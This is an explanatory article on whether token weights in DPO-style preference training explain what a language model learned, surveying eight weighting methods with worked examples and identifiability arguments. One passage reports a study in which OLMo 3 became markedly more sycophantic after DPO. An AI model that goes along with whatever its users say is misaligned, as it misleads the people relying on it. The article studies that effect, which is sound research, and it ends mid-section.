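# Can the weights used in preference training explain what a model learned?

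## Preference training, token weights and what counts as an explanation

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Developers first train the model to predict large amounts of text, and then use post-training to shape how it answers people. In one part of post-training, a rater (a person or another model) compares two responses to the same prompt and marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. The two responses form a preference pair, and learning from such pairs is called preference training.

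A common method of preference training is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback. *WildTrace* (2026) lists the usual ingredients of post-training as supervised fine-tuning (imitation of example answers), DPO and reinforcement learning. But according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, developers often skip preference tuning for reasoning and agent work, where a program can check the result.

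A rater's mark applies to a whole response and doesn't show which words earned it. Several methods therefore give each token its own weight in the training objective, on the grounds that some words matter more to a preference than others. Papers on these methods often print responses with the heavily weighted words in a darker colour, and some offer the weights as an explanation. *Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes its own as "explicit, interpretable importance weights" and adds that if the model reinforces a bias, the weights make its source "explicit and detectable". *TIS-DPO* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) credits its weights with the "ability to identify key token positions". Whether the weights support these claims depends on what kind of number they are, which can be seen from their role in the loss, the quantity that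 training tries to reduce.

### From a comparison to a loss

The usual link between a rater's choice and something a computer can optimise is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each response to a prompt has a hidden score, its reward r, and that

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50 percent, and a lead of 1 gives 73 percent. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to both rewards leaves the prediction as it was.

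In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a separate reward model to predict the raters' choices under this formula. They then train the language model to write responses that score well. A language model that chased the score alone could wander off into text on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. To prevent this, developers keep a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, the reference model, and maximise

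average reward − β × KL(trained model, reference model).

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence. If p(y) is the probability that the trained model gives to a response y, and q(y) is the probability under the reference model, the divergence is the average of log[p(y)/q(y)] over the trained model's own responses. It is zero when the two models give every response the same probability. The second term is the KL penalty, and β sets how large the penalty is for a given divergence.

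DPO gets rid of the reward model by a change of variables. For any given reward, the model that maximises this objective is known:

p(y) = q(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

It takes the reference model's probabilities and tilts them toward high reward, and Z rescales them so that they add up to one. Computing Z is impractical, because it is a sum over every possible response. But one can also solve the equation for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log[p(y)/q(y)] + β log Z. Now Z depends only on the prompt, both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards. Z therefore cancels, and what remains is the DPO loss for one pair:

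loss = −log σ( β log[p(chosen)/q(chosen)] − β log[p(rejected)/q(rejected)] ).

Training lowers this number by widening the gap between the two terms. The formula does not require the chosen response to become more probable, and often it does not. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on summaries of Reddit posts. When supervised fine-tuning came before DPO, the terms for the chosen and rejected summaries both fell during training, while the gap between them grew.

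### Where a token weight enters

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so the DPO loss is also a difference of two sums over tokens:

loss = −log σ( Σ β log[p(t)/q(t)] over the chosen tokens − Σ β log[p(t)/q(t)] over the rejected tokens ).

A weighted method multiplies each term by a number w(t) before adding up:

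loss = −log σ( Σ w(t) β log[p(t)/q(t)] over the chosen tokens − Σ w(t) β log[p(t)/q(t)] over the rejected tokens ).

*Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (Li, Huzhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this as a general form, with plain DPO as the special case in which every weight is 1. Some methods add further terms to the loss, but the weights enter the loss through these sums. When many of the weights are zero or close to zero, the set of weights is a mask.

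In this made-up example of the arithmetic, the prompt is "Is the museum open on Monday?", the chosen response is "Sorry, it is closed" (five tokens, counting the comma), and the rejected one is "Yes, it is open". Training is already under way, with β set to 0.1.

| Token in the chosen response | Probability, reference model | Probability, trained model | β log(p/q) | Token weight | Weighted term |
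|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.069 | 0.75 | 0.052 |
| , | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| it | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| is | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| closed | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.041 | 2.00 | 0.081 |
| Sum | | | 0.110 | 5.00 | 0.133 |

Suppose the rejected response has become a third as probable as it was, which gives a sum of −0.110, and its weights are all 1. Plain DPO then gives a gap of 0.220 and a loss of 0.589, while the weights in the table give a gap of 0.243 and a loss of 0.579. At the start of training, the two models are identical, so every term is zero and the loss is 0.693 whatever the weights are.

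The weights make little difference to the loss and mainly alter the next training step. Differentiating the loss gives a push of β × (1 − σ(gap)) × w(t) on the log-probability of each token in the chosen response, which is 0.088 for "closed" and 0.033 for each of the other four. Tokens in the rejected response get a push of the same form in the opposite direction. Plain DPO therefore pushes down even tokens with nothing wrong with them, such as "it is" in this example. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism in *GAW-PO*, where the tokens are correct arithmetic inside a wrong solution.

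This push still doesn't measure a token's effect on the network. Dutulescu and colleagues point out that a token the model already predicts with confidence contributes very little, because the size of a token's gradient, measured at the raw scores from which the model computes its probabilities, is 2(1 − p), where p is the token's probability. "Sorry" has a probability of 0.20 and "is" has 0.90. They have the same weight in the table and would get the same shade in a heat map, but the gradient at the raw scores is eight times as large for "Sorry".

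### Three numbers behind similar pictures

Heat maps over tokens look much alike, whatever number supplies the colour. At least three different numbers do so in work on preference training.

A token weight is part of the loss and sets how much that token's term counts in the sum, whether the weight is fixed or learned. Liu and colleagues compute their weights in advance and hold them fixed, so the complete heat map exists before preference training has changed the model. In other methods, the weights change as the model trains. *SparsePO* (Christopoulou, Cardenas and colleagues, 2024), for example, learns a mask this way.

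The implicit token reward, β log[p(t)/q(t)], compares the trained model with the reference model and is shown in the third column of figures in the table. It is zero for every token before training starts. In the museum example, the reward is highest for "Sorry", while the weight is highest for "closed". They can differ because the reward measures how far a token's probability has moved, while the weight measures how strongly the loss counts that movement. The 2024 paper by Rafailov and colleagues contains a well-known picture of implicit token rewards. They took a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changed the salary to 250k and the entry-level job to a management position, and coloured both versions by reward. The altered words stood out. They read this as a sign that DPO can assign credit or blame to the right tokens, and they call the evidence qualitative.

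An attribution is a score for how much an input or token contributed to an output quantity, which the researcher must choose. For example, a researcher could ask which words of the museum prompt raise the probability of "closed", or which words of the response raise a reward model's score. The two questions can have different answers for the same text. Saliency is attribution that uses gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in the input.

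An attribution score can be used to weight tokens in training. Yang and colleagues start from a saliency score for the model's strongest next-token prediction at the end of a response, blend it with a bell curve over token positions, and use the result as a token weight. The saliency score is an attribution for that prediction, which differs from the rater's choice between two responses, and connecting the two would take a further argument.

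### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses two standard terms from research on explaining language models. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's reasoning process. It can have either property without the other.

They illustrate the gap with an imaginary system that shows users a heat map beside every answer. The map highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the answers that come with sensible-looking maps, so they make better decisions. The maps are useful, and on correct answers they can look convincing, but by design they contain nothing about how the system reached its output.

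Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, since people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. For example, readers who see "closed" in dark red in a picture of token weights will probably find the picture convincing, because "closed" is the word they would have picked. Their reaction shows that the picture matches their expectations, and it would be the same if the training had in fact taught the model to begin its answers with "Sorry".

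They also warn against accepting a method as "inherently interpretable" without testing it. Token weights are easy to trust in this way because they are part of the training computation rather than added afterwards. They describe the loss faithfully by construction, because a weight of 2 doubles the token's term. But the claim about detecting bias also concerns what the model learned, which the construction of the loss does not establish. Faithfulness in this wider sense applies to the training process as well as to a single prediction, so a faithful explanation would identify the content that changed the model.

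Faithfulness is harder to test than to define. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on proxies, each with its own assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation is strictly faithful and call for measuring how faithful an explanation is.

### Four questions a weight might answer

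When someone says that token weights show what a model learned, the claim could be about any of four things:

- What did the raters prefer? This is a fact about people or about the models that stand in for them. One could study it by editing responses and seeing whether the choice flips.
- Which content did the training loss push on? Here the weights are direct evidence, though as the museum example shows, the size of each token's gradient also counts.
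- What changed in the model? The answer requires a comparison between the trained model and the reference model, in their probabilities or in their internal workings.
- How will the model behave in new cases? Only tests on new prompts can answer this, or an explanation good enough to predict their outcome.

The four questions need separate answers. Raters may like certain words without the loss rewarding them, the loss may reward words without the model learning them, and the model may learn words without later producing them. The second kind of failure occurred with the chosen Reddit summaries, whose probabilities fell even though the loss rewarded them. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) reports worse cases, in which probability moved from the preferred responses to responses with the opposite meaning.

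The answers differ more in a case from the training of OLMo 3, a family of models whose training data and intermediate versions are public. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) traces sycophantic agreement, a model's tendency to go along with what its user says, through the stages of post-training. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the rate more than doubled after the DPO stage, and the behavior persisted through the reinforcement learning that followed.

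For 125,000 of the preference pairs in that stage, no rater compared the two responses. The developers took the chosen response from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected one from a much smaller relative, Qwen3-0.6B, on the rule of thumb that the larger model writes better answers. If the loss was plain DPO, it gave every token of the chosen responses the same upward weight and every token of the rejected ones the same downward weight, so a heat map of those weights would show no differences between tokens within a response. As far as this measurement goes, the model changed in how readily it agrees with people, and the change showed up in its behaviour on test prompts.

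The rise after DPO does not by itself prove that these pairs were the cause, since the stage also used other data. However, a model trained only on the large-versus-small pairs agreed with users more often than one trained only on pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged, which suggests that the cause was how the pairs were built. If neutral data are enough to pass the habit on, as the paper's title states, a more elaborate weighting of the tokens might not have exposed it either, because the responses need not contain any sycophantic words.

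## What each weighting formula measures

Every token weight is evidence about what the loss emphasized. Whether it is also evidence about what the raters preferred, or what changed in the model, depends on how the method computes it. Methods differ widely in this. One counts words in the training data, another uses the attention of a judge model, and others compare gradients or probabilities.

One way to test whether a weighting formula uses the rater's choices is to delete the labels showing which response in each pair the rater chose, then try to compute the weights. If the formula still works, it doesn't use those choices, however sensible the highlighted words look. This is true of three of the eight methods below.

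### Weights that need no preference labels

The simplest of the three is Frequency-hard DPO, a method from Saini, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization*. A few very common tokens make up much of any response and turn up on both sides of a pair. In HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human judgements on chatbot answers, 69 of them account for 55 percent of the response text. The method counts the tokens in 4,000 training pairs, adding chosen and rejected responses together, and sets

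w(v) = 0 if token v makes up more than 0.2 percent of the count, and 1 otherwise.

The mask then stays the same throughout training. One version removes 50 tokens, including "the", "is", "it", "to", the comma and the asterisks that mark bold text. In the museum example, it removes the comma, "it" and "is" from both responses, leaving "Sorry" and "closed" in one and "Yes" and "open" in the other. This is useful because the shared words don't answer the visitor's question. But the mask also gives "in" and "on" a weight of zero everywhere, even in a pair where the rater's choice depended on that one preposition.

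A token's probability can still change when its weight is zero, because all tokens share the network's parameters. The token also stays in the context from which the model predicts later words. Masking some tokens changes the push on the rest, because that push contains the factor 1 − σ(gap) and removing terms changes the gap. Suppose the gap is normally 1.5 and common tokens supply 0.5 of it. The factor is 0.18 with them and 0.27 without them, so the remaining tokens get a push about one and a half times as strong, although their weight is 1 in both cases.

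Because the counts combine both responses, swapping the labels leaves the mask unchanged. Saini and colleagues' evidence that common tokens carry little of the preference comes from a separate experiment. They removed tokens from HH-RLHF responses, had an existing reward model, PairRM, pick the better response in each pair, and compared its picks with the human labels. Agreement was 67.8 percent for complete responses and 51.7 percent, close to chance, when only the common tokens remained. It was 61.4 percent without the common tokens, compared with 56.7 percent when they deleted the same number of tokens at random. They acknowledge that scores for such broken text are a rough measure. The result supports a general rule about common tokens, but it does not show which of the other tokens mattered in a given pair, since the mask gives them all the same weight.

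TI-DPO, the method of Yang and colleagues, looks more like an explanation because it starts from a gradient. TI-DPO takes the largest raw score, or logit, at the final position of a response and measures how strongly it reacts to small changes in each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token at the model's input. The sum of the absolute values of that gradient is the token's saliency, I(t). The weight mixes it with a bell curve over positions:

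w(t) = λ × I(t) / (sum of I over the response) + (1 − λ) × bell(t),

bell(t) = exp(−½ × [(t − m) / s]²).

Here m is the middle of the response, s is a quarter of its length, and λ sets the mixture.

The largest logit belongs to the model's most likely next token, which near the end of a response may well be a full stop. The saliency therefore measures which earlier words influence that prediction, and it would be the same if the rater had rejected the response. Yang and colleagues introduce the score by calling a token critical if it "significantly impacts the reward", but the formula contains no reward. To include the preference, they would have to differentiate something that depends on it, such as a reward model's score or the gap in the DPO loss. Taking absolute values also removes the sign, so a word that lowers the largest logit scores as high as one that raises it.

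The bell curve depends on a token's position, not its content. It is meant to offset a known tendency of language models to neglect the middle of a long text. At the two ends of a response, it falls to about 0.14 of its height in the middle. If both parts of the mixture add up to one over the response and λ is 0.5, a token in the exact middle with no saliency gets the same weight as a first token with nearly one and a half times the average saliency. A reader therefore can't tell from a heat map of the mixture whether saliency or position made a word dark.

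TI-DPO recomputes its token weights for every batch from the model in training. After a few training steps, the preference labels can affect the weights indirectly, because preference training has changed the model that produces them. A heat map of the weights from later in training mixes that influence with ordinary dependence between words, and the formula has no term that separates the two. The weights are also an incomplete record of what the loss pushed on, because the loss has a second term that doesn't use them. That term pulls a response the model has just generated toward the chosen response and away from the rejected one.

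A third label-free formula at least puts the two responses side by side. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, show both to the reference model, hide the labels, and ask it to name the better one as "A" or "B". Attention is the mechanism through which a language model draws on earlier tokens while it processes the current one, and it gives each earlier token a share. Their method, AttentionPO, reads off the shares at the position of the verdict. It uses the last layer of the network and averages over the attention heads, which are parallel copies of the mechanism. It then repeats the procedure with the responses in the opposite order, takes the mean, and rescales the shares so that they add up to one within each response. With a(t) for the result,

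w(t) = (number of tokens in the response) × a(t).

The average weight is then 1, as in plain DPO. In a 200-token response, a token that receives 2 percent of the attention gets a weight of 4.

Language models tend to put a large share of attention on the first token, whatever it is. This is called the attention sink. In one of the two Llama 3 models that Huang and colleagues trained, the first token received 12.55 percent of the attention. They found that such opening tokens are usually unimportant, so before training they reset the first token's weight to the average. The correction is reasonable, but the need for it shows that a large share of attention can have nothing to do with a word's importance.

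We could learn something about the raters' preferences from these weights only if the reference model judged the pair for the same reasons as the raters and its attention revealed those reasons. The formula doesn't test either condition. It uses the attention whichever response the model picks, so it produces weights even when the model disagrees with the rater. In the experiments, the raters were also models. GPT-4 graded the responses in one dataset and PairRM graded those in the other, while the attention came from Llama 3 models with 8 billion parameters. Because AttentionPO takes its weights from the reference model, they can't show what training changed.

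### Weights that compare chosen with rejected text

In TIS-DPO, preference labels enter the weights themselves. Liu and colleagues argue that DPO would be most stable on ideal data in which every token of a response had the same expected reward, because no token would then need special treatment. Real responses mix good and bad tokens. To make up for this they borrow importance sampling, a statistical technique that reweights a sample from one distribution so that it can stand in for a sample from another. The right weight depends on each token's reward, which nobody knows. They estimate it with two contrasting models, one that leans toward the preferred kind of text (p+) and one that leans toward the other kind (p−):

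r(t) = log[p+(t) / p−(t)], clamped between −0.5 and 1.5,

w(t) = exp(r(t)) in a chosen response and exp(−r(t)) in a rejected one.

Suppose the first model gives "closed" a probability of 0.60 and the second gives it 0.22. The ratio is about 2.7 and its logarithm about 1.0. The token "closed" gets a weight of 2.72 in the chosen response. If it had the same two probabilities in a rejected response, its weight would be 0.37.

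| Log-ratio | After clamping | Weight in a chosen response | Weight in a rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3.0 | −0.5 | 0.61 | 1.65 |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.61 | 1.65 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.37 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.48 | 0.22 |
| 3.0 | 1.5 | 4.48 | 0.22 |

The clamp keeps extreme ratios from making training unstable, but it also limits what the weights can show. A chosen token can count up to 4.48 times as much as in plain DPO, while a rejected token can count at most 1.65 times as much. A rejected token reaches that limit once the second model assigns it 1.65 times the probability that the first model does. A slightly unfortunate word and an appalling one in a rejected response can therefore have the same weight.

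The log-ratio measures different things depending on where the two models come from, and Liu and colleagues try three sources. The first, which takes the least compute, is a single model given two instructions, one to be a harmless assistant and the other to be a harmful one. This ratio reflects what the model associates with the words of the instructions. Raters' labels don't affect the ratio and only decide the sign in the exponent. The second source is a pair of copies, one fine-tuned to imitate the chosen responses and the other to imitate the rejected ones. The third is a pair of models trained with DPO, one on the original data and the other on the same data with every label swapped.

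In the last two versions, the ratio can provide evidence of what the raters preferred, to the extent that two models have learned it from the raters' choices. The ratio measures an association, so if the chosen responses in a dataset happen to be more formal, formal words can get high ratios even if no rater cared about formality.

In the version with two DPO runs, both models start from the same copy, so the log-ratio equals the difference between their implicit token rewards, divided by β. The heat map therefore shows what plain DPO did to two trial models. The developers want a third model, and the map doesn't show what changed in that one.

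These weights also reveal little about which response was preferred, so a reader has to get that from the response's label. If every label in the dataset were swapped, the two models would trade places and the sign in the exponent would flip, and these changes would cancel out. Tokens with log-ratios between −0.5 and 0.5 would keep exactly the same weight, and others could change only because of the clamp. A dark word is one that fits its own side of the comparison, whether that side is preferred or rejected.

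GAW-PO also uses both responses, but for another purpose. Dutulescu and colleagues want to spare the harmless parts of a rejected response, so they leave every chosen token at 1 and lower the weights of rejected tokens only. For each rejected token they compute g(t), the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the model's parameters. This is the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make the token more likely. They compute a similar direction for the chosen response, g+, and take the dot product of the two, which is positive when the directions broadly agree. In that case, a step that makes the rejected token less likely will tend to make the chosen response less likely too. The weight is

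w(t) = σ(−s(t) / largest absolute s in the response),

where s(t) is the larger of two dot products, one with g+ for the same pair and one with the average g+ over the whole dataset. A token can thus earn protection either because its own partner response needs it or because chosen responses in general do.

Gradients over all the parameters of a large model would take too much computation, so Dutulescu and colleagues measure them on an adapter, a small set of parameters that they attach to the model for this purpose. They also divide each chosen token's gradient by 2(1 − p), its size at the raw scores, so that a few surprising tokens don't determine the whole direction. These two choices make s(t) an index of interference, not an exact forecast of how much less likely the chosen response would become.

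The weights can only range from 0.27 to 0.73, because the fraction inside σ always lies between −1 and 1. Dutulescu and colleagues give the range as 0 to 1 and write that conflicting tokens keep weights closer to 1. A token whose gradient is unrelated to the chosen response gets 0.5, and every rejected token, including the most conflicting, gets a smaller weight than in plain DPO. The weights are also scaled separately for each response, so equal weights in two responses can represent very different amounts of interference.

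A low GAW-PO weight is easy to misread as evidence about the raters. It means that suppressing the token would have a harmful side effect, but the token may have played no part in the rater's choice. The weight is more relevant to what changes in the model, because it estimates a side effect of training before training happens. The estimate applies to small steps from the starting point, but Dutulescu and colleagues compute it once and keep it fixed as the model moves away from that point.

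### Weights that change as the model trains

The mask in SparsePO is itself a product of training. Christopoulou and colleagues start from the hidden states of the reference model, the lists of numbers that represent a token at each layer of the network. Write h(l) for the hidden state at layer l. The method computes one value per layer and then combines the layers:

m(l) = ReLU(a(l) · h(l) + b(l)),

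w(t) = ReLU(sum of c(l) × m(l) over all layers).

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the mask can contain exact zeros. The coefficients a, b and c are learned on the same preference loss as the language model, and the finished model runs without them. SparsePO's loss also includes a KL term with token weights, which can come from this mask or a separate one.

Training such a mask tends to shift weight toward tokens that are already moving in the desired direction. Leaving the KL part aside, a higher weight on a chosen token lowers the loss if the token has become more likely than it was under the reference model, and raises the loss if it has become less likely. The reverse is true for rejected tokens. The tokens that gain weight may be the words that decided the rater's choice, and they often should be in a dataset where one obvious feature separates good from bad responses. But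 weighting any token that widens the gap between chosen and rejected responses lowers the loss, and a word that merely correlates with the preferred responses can widen it too.

The mask can also use only distinctions that exist in the reference model, because its input comes from that model, which stays frozen. The mask applies the same coefficients to the chosen and rejected responses, so a similar token in a similar context will get a similar weight in either response. Christopoulou and colleagues first tried separate coefficients, but these overfitted. The derivation of the loss divides by the mask and requires it to stay above zero, so it doesn't cover the tokens whose weights ReLU sets to zero.

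The same paper includes MaPO, a variant whose weights are not learned. It averages the reference model's internal activations at each token and compares the average with the rest of the response. MaPO's weights, like those of a frequency mask, don't depend on the labels and would be the same if the labels were deleted.

Se-DPO draws on the model in training itself. Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, use the implicit token reward. They ignore its sign and combine its size with the entropy H(t) of the reference model, a measure of how uncertain that model is about the next token. A small network f with 65 parameters turns the two numbers into one, and a division makes the weights in each response average 1:

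w(t) = f(|β log[p(t)/q(t)]|, H(t)) / (mean of f over the response).

The method sets all weights to 1 for roughly the first 4 percent of training, then recomputes them at every step while training f and the model together on the preference loss.

The formula is derived by treating each implicit token reward as a true reward plus noise. The weight that gives the least noisy total for a given amount of signal is then proportional to the size of the token's true reward divided by the variance of its noise. Neither quantity is known, so the formula uses the implicit reward in place of the true reward and entropy in place of the noise variance. Entropy had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the variance that Zhao and colleagues measured during training.

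In the museum example, if the weights were proportional to the size of the implicit token reward, "Sorry" would get 3.15, "closed" 1.85 and the other three tokens nothing. The tokens whose probabilities have changed most would get the strongest push to change further. Because size ignores the sign, a chosen token that has become less likely would get the same weight as one that has become more likely by the same factor.

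Of all the weights here, these are the most closely tied to what has changed in the model. But the implicit token reward is better for showing that change, because it keeps its sign and doesn't pass through a second network. Zhao and colleagues concede that this reward is only one of many ways to divide a response's reward among its tokens. A heat map would also depend on when in training it was made. In one of their tests, only 33.6 percent of the tokens with the highest weights early in training were still in the top fifth at the end.

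The weights can also be interpreted as the local strength of the KL penalty, but two of the papers contradict each other on what a high weight means. Huang and colleagues interpret it as a stricter penalty, which gives important tokens less freedom to depart from the reference model, whereas Zhao and colleagues interpret it as a looser penalty, which gives them more. In both losses, the weight multiplies log[p(t)/q(t)] in the same way, and the algebra favours the first interpretation. If the penalty at a position is β(t) instead of β, solving for the reward gives β(t) × log[p(t)/q(t)] plus a term for Z, so a larger multiplier goes with a larger penalty. The Se-DPO paper also contains this equation, but then defines the weight as β/β(t), which inverts the ratio. The derivation contradicts any caption that describes the dark words in a Se-DPO heat map as the ones most free to change. A high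 weight can still mean both a stricter penalty and a stronger push, because each bit of movement counts for more and the token needs to move less to produce a given gap.

PORT differs in kind from the other seven, because its weights are about mistakes in the labels. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, start from the fact that raters sometimes mark the wrong response, in which case the whole push goes in the wrong direction. By their analysis, the weight at a position should shrink as a wrong label becomes more probable and as the gradient there becomes larger. Since neither is cheap to find out, they use a substitute. They rank all tokens in a batch by their probability under the current model, from 0 for the least likely to 1 for the most likely, and match the two responses position by position. Each position gets one weight, which both of its tokens share:

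w(t) = 1.5 × exp(−0.3 × [rank of rejected token t − rank of chosen token t]).

The paper's diagram of the procedure prints the exponent with the opposite sign, but the explanation in the text fits the version given here.

The weight is high when the model already assigns a higher probability to the chosen token than to the rejected one. When the rejected token is more likely, PORT treats this as a sign of a wrong label and lowers the weight. It would treat an unusual but genuine preference the same way as a careless label. The weights therefore show where labels agree with the model's existing predictions, which makes them poor evidence of what raters wanted when their preferences differed from those predictions.

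Several features of the formula weaken even that interpretation. With these settings the weights run from 1.11 to 2.02, so no position counts for less than in plain DPO, and the suspicious ones lose influence only relative to the rest. The substitute has a correlation of 0.45 with the quantity it replaces, so it accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. The analysis assumes that swapping the two responses would not change the weight, but in the formula a swap reverses the effect, so a weight of 1.74 would drop to 1.29. Matching by position is also crude. In the museum example it happens to pair "Sorry" with "Yes" and "closed" with "open", but if the chosen response had begun "We are sorry", it would have paired "We" with "Yes" and "closed" with nothing.

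### The methods side by side

None of the eight formulas contains anything about new prompts, so none can show how the model will behave in new cases. All eight describe how the loss pushes the model, with the gap already noted for TI-DPO. The last column of the table lists what else a weight could be relevant to in principle, without considering any test of whether it is.

| Method | Source of the weight | Do preference labels enter? | Fixed or learned? | Could also bear on |
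|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency-hard DPO, Saini and colleagues | Token counts over both responses | No | Fixed before training | Nothing further |
| TI-DPO, Yang and colleagues | Gradient of the largest final logit, plus a bell curve over positions | Not in the formula, only through the model in training | Recomputed for each batch | Nothing further without a link from the next-token prediction to the preference |
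| AttentionPO, Huang and colleagues | Attention of the reference model while it judges the pair | No | Fixed before training | Raters' preferences, if the reference model shares their reasons and its attention reveals them |
| TIS-DPO, Liu and colleagues | Log-ratio of two contrasting models | Yes, though with contrasting prompts only in the sign | Fixed before training | Raters' preferences, if the contrasting models learned from the labels |
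| GAW-PO, Dutulescu and colleagues | Agreement between the gradients of rejected tokens and chosen responses | Yes | Fixed before training | Change in the model, as an estimate made at the start |
| SparsePO, Christopoulou and colleagues | Small ReLU network on the reference model's hidden states | Yes, through the loss | Learned, then discarded | Raters' preferences, as far as they coincide with what widens the gap |
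| Se-DPO, Zhao and colleagues | Size of the implicit token reward and entropy of the reference model | Yes, through the model in training and the loss | Recomputed at each step by a learned network | Change in the model on its training responses, without direction |
| PORT, Zhu and colleagues | Difference in probability rank between the tokens at the same position | Yes | Recomputed as the model changes | Whether a label agrees with the model's expectations |

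## What the mathematics allows a weight to show

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a rater's choice gives information only about the difference between the total rewards of two responses, so many ways of dividing those totals among the tokens fit the choice equally well.

### Many token rewards fit the same preferences

The table shows two hypothetical sets of word rewards for two short answers to the museum question. In version A, the word "closed" has a reward of 3 and every other word has none. Version B keeps each answer's total the same but divides it differently among the words.

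| Response | Token rewards, version A | Total | Token rewards, version B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is closed | 0, 0, 3 | 3 | 2, −1, 2 | 3 |
| It is open | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 2, −1, −1 | 0 |

In both versions "It is closed" leads by 3, so the Bradley-Terry model predicts that raters will choose it 95 percent of the time. A heat map would colour only "closed" in version A but would make "It" equally dark in version B.

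Version B comes from version A by potential-based shaping, a technique from reinforcement learning. One gives every partial text a number of one's choice, its potential Φ, and sets

new reward of a token = old reward + Φ(text after the token) − Φ(text before the token).

Here Φ is 0 before the response begins, 2 after "It", 1 after "It is", and 0 once the response is complete. "It" gets 0 + 2 − 0 = 2, "is" gets 0 + 1 − 2 = −1, and "closed" gets 3 + 0 − 1 = 2. Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so the total stays the same. Both responses begin with "It is", so the rewards for these two words must change in both. If they changed only in the chosen response, the same word after the same prompt would have two different rewards.

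Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that shaping of this kind never changes which behaviour is optimal. They also proved that any other change to the rewards, apart from rescaling them all, can change the optimal behaviour unless one assumes more about the task. Rafailov and colleagues extended the result to language models and showed that equivalent token rewards also predict the same preferences. This is because the formula for the optimal model under a KL penalty contains only the total reward of each response.

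A model's raw scores have the same freedom. Scores of 2 and 1 for two tokens give probabilities of 73 and 27 percent, and so do scores of 5 and 4. Rafailov and colleagues interpret these scores as estimates of future reward, so the same model can correspond to different token rewards.

More data would not settle the matter, because no amount of preference data can distinguish two reward functions that produce exactly the same preferences, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. By their criterion, the data are sufficient for a given question if every reward function that fits them gives the same answer. Versions A and B have the same optimal model, so the ambiguity does not matter to someone who only wants to train a model. It does matter to someone who wants to know which word earned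 the reward, because "closed" ranks first on its own in version A and ties with "It" for first in version B.

### Credit for what comes later

The implicit token reward, β log[p(t)/q(t)], is one particular choice among these equivalent rewards. Rafailov and colleagues show that for a model that has reached the optimum,

implicit token reward = token's reward + V(text after the token) − V(text before the token).

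V is the expected future value of a partial text. It equals β times the logarithm of the average of exp(future reward/β) over the reference model's possible continuations. V serves as the potential here, so a token can score high because of what it leads to.

Two-word versions of the museum answers, with β set to 1, show the size of the effect. The reference model begins with "Sorry" or "Yes", each with a probability of 0.5. After "Sorry" it continues with "closed" 90 percent of the time and "open" 10 percent, and after "Yes" the percentages are reversed. Only "closed" has a reward, which is 3. The expected future value is then 2.36 at the start, 2.90 after "Sorry" and 1.07 after "Yes".

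| Token | Reward | Probability, reference model | Probability, optimal model | Implicit token reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 0 | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| closed, after "Sorry" | 3 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| Yes | 0 | 0.50 | 0.14 | −1.29 |
| closed, after "Yes" | 3 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 1.93 |

In "Sorry closed", the whole reward belongs to "closed", but "Sorry" has more than five times the implicit token reward. Once the model has written "Sorry", it would write "closed" anyway, so writing "closed" adds little. "Closed" earns the same reward in both answers, but its implicit token reward is 0.10 in this one and 1.93 in the other. Se-DPO and the version of TIS-DPO that uses two DPO runs build their weights from implicit token rewards, so their heat maps mix a word's own reward with the value of what usually follows it.

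The equation also assumes that the model can represent the optimum. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example in which it can't. Three responses have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, but the model has only one adjustable parameter, which raises the first response's implicit reward by as much as it lowers the second's. Near the starting point, the implicit rewards can therefore only be α, −α and 0. If most of the data compare the first response with the third, fitting them pushes α toward 1, and the model ranks the first response above the second, although the second has the highest reward. Here the implicit rewards are wrong even for complete responses, before anyone divides them among tokens.

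### A weight and a log-ratio enter as a product

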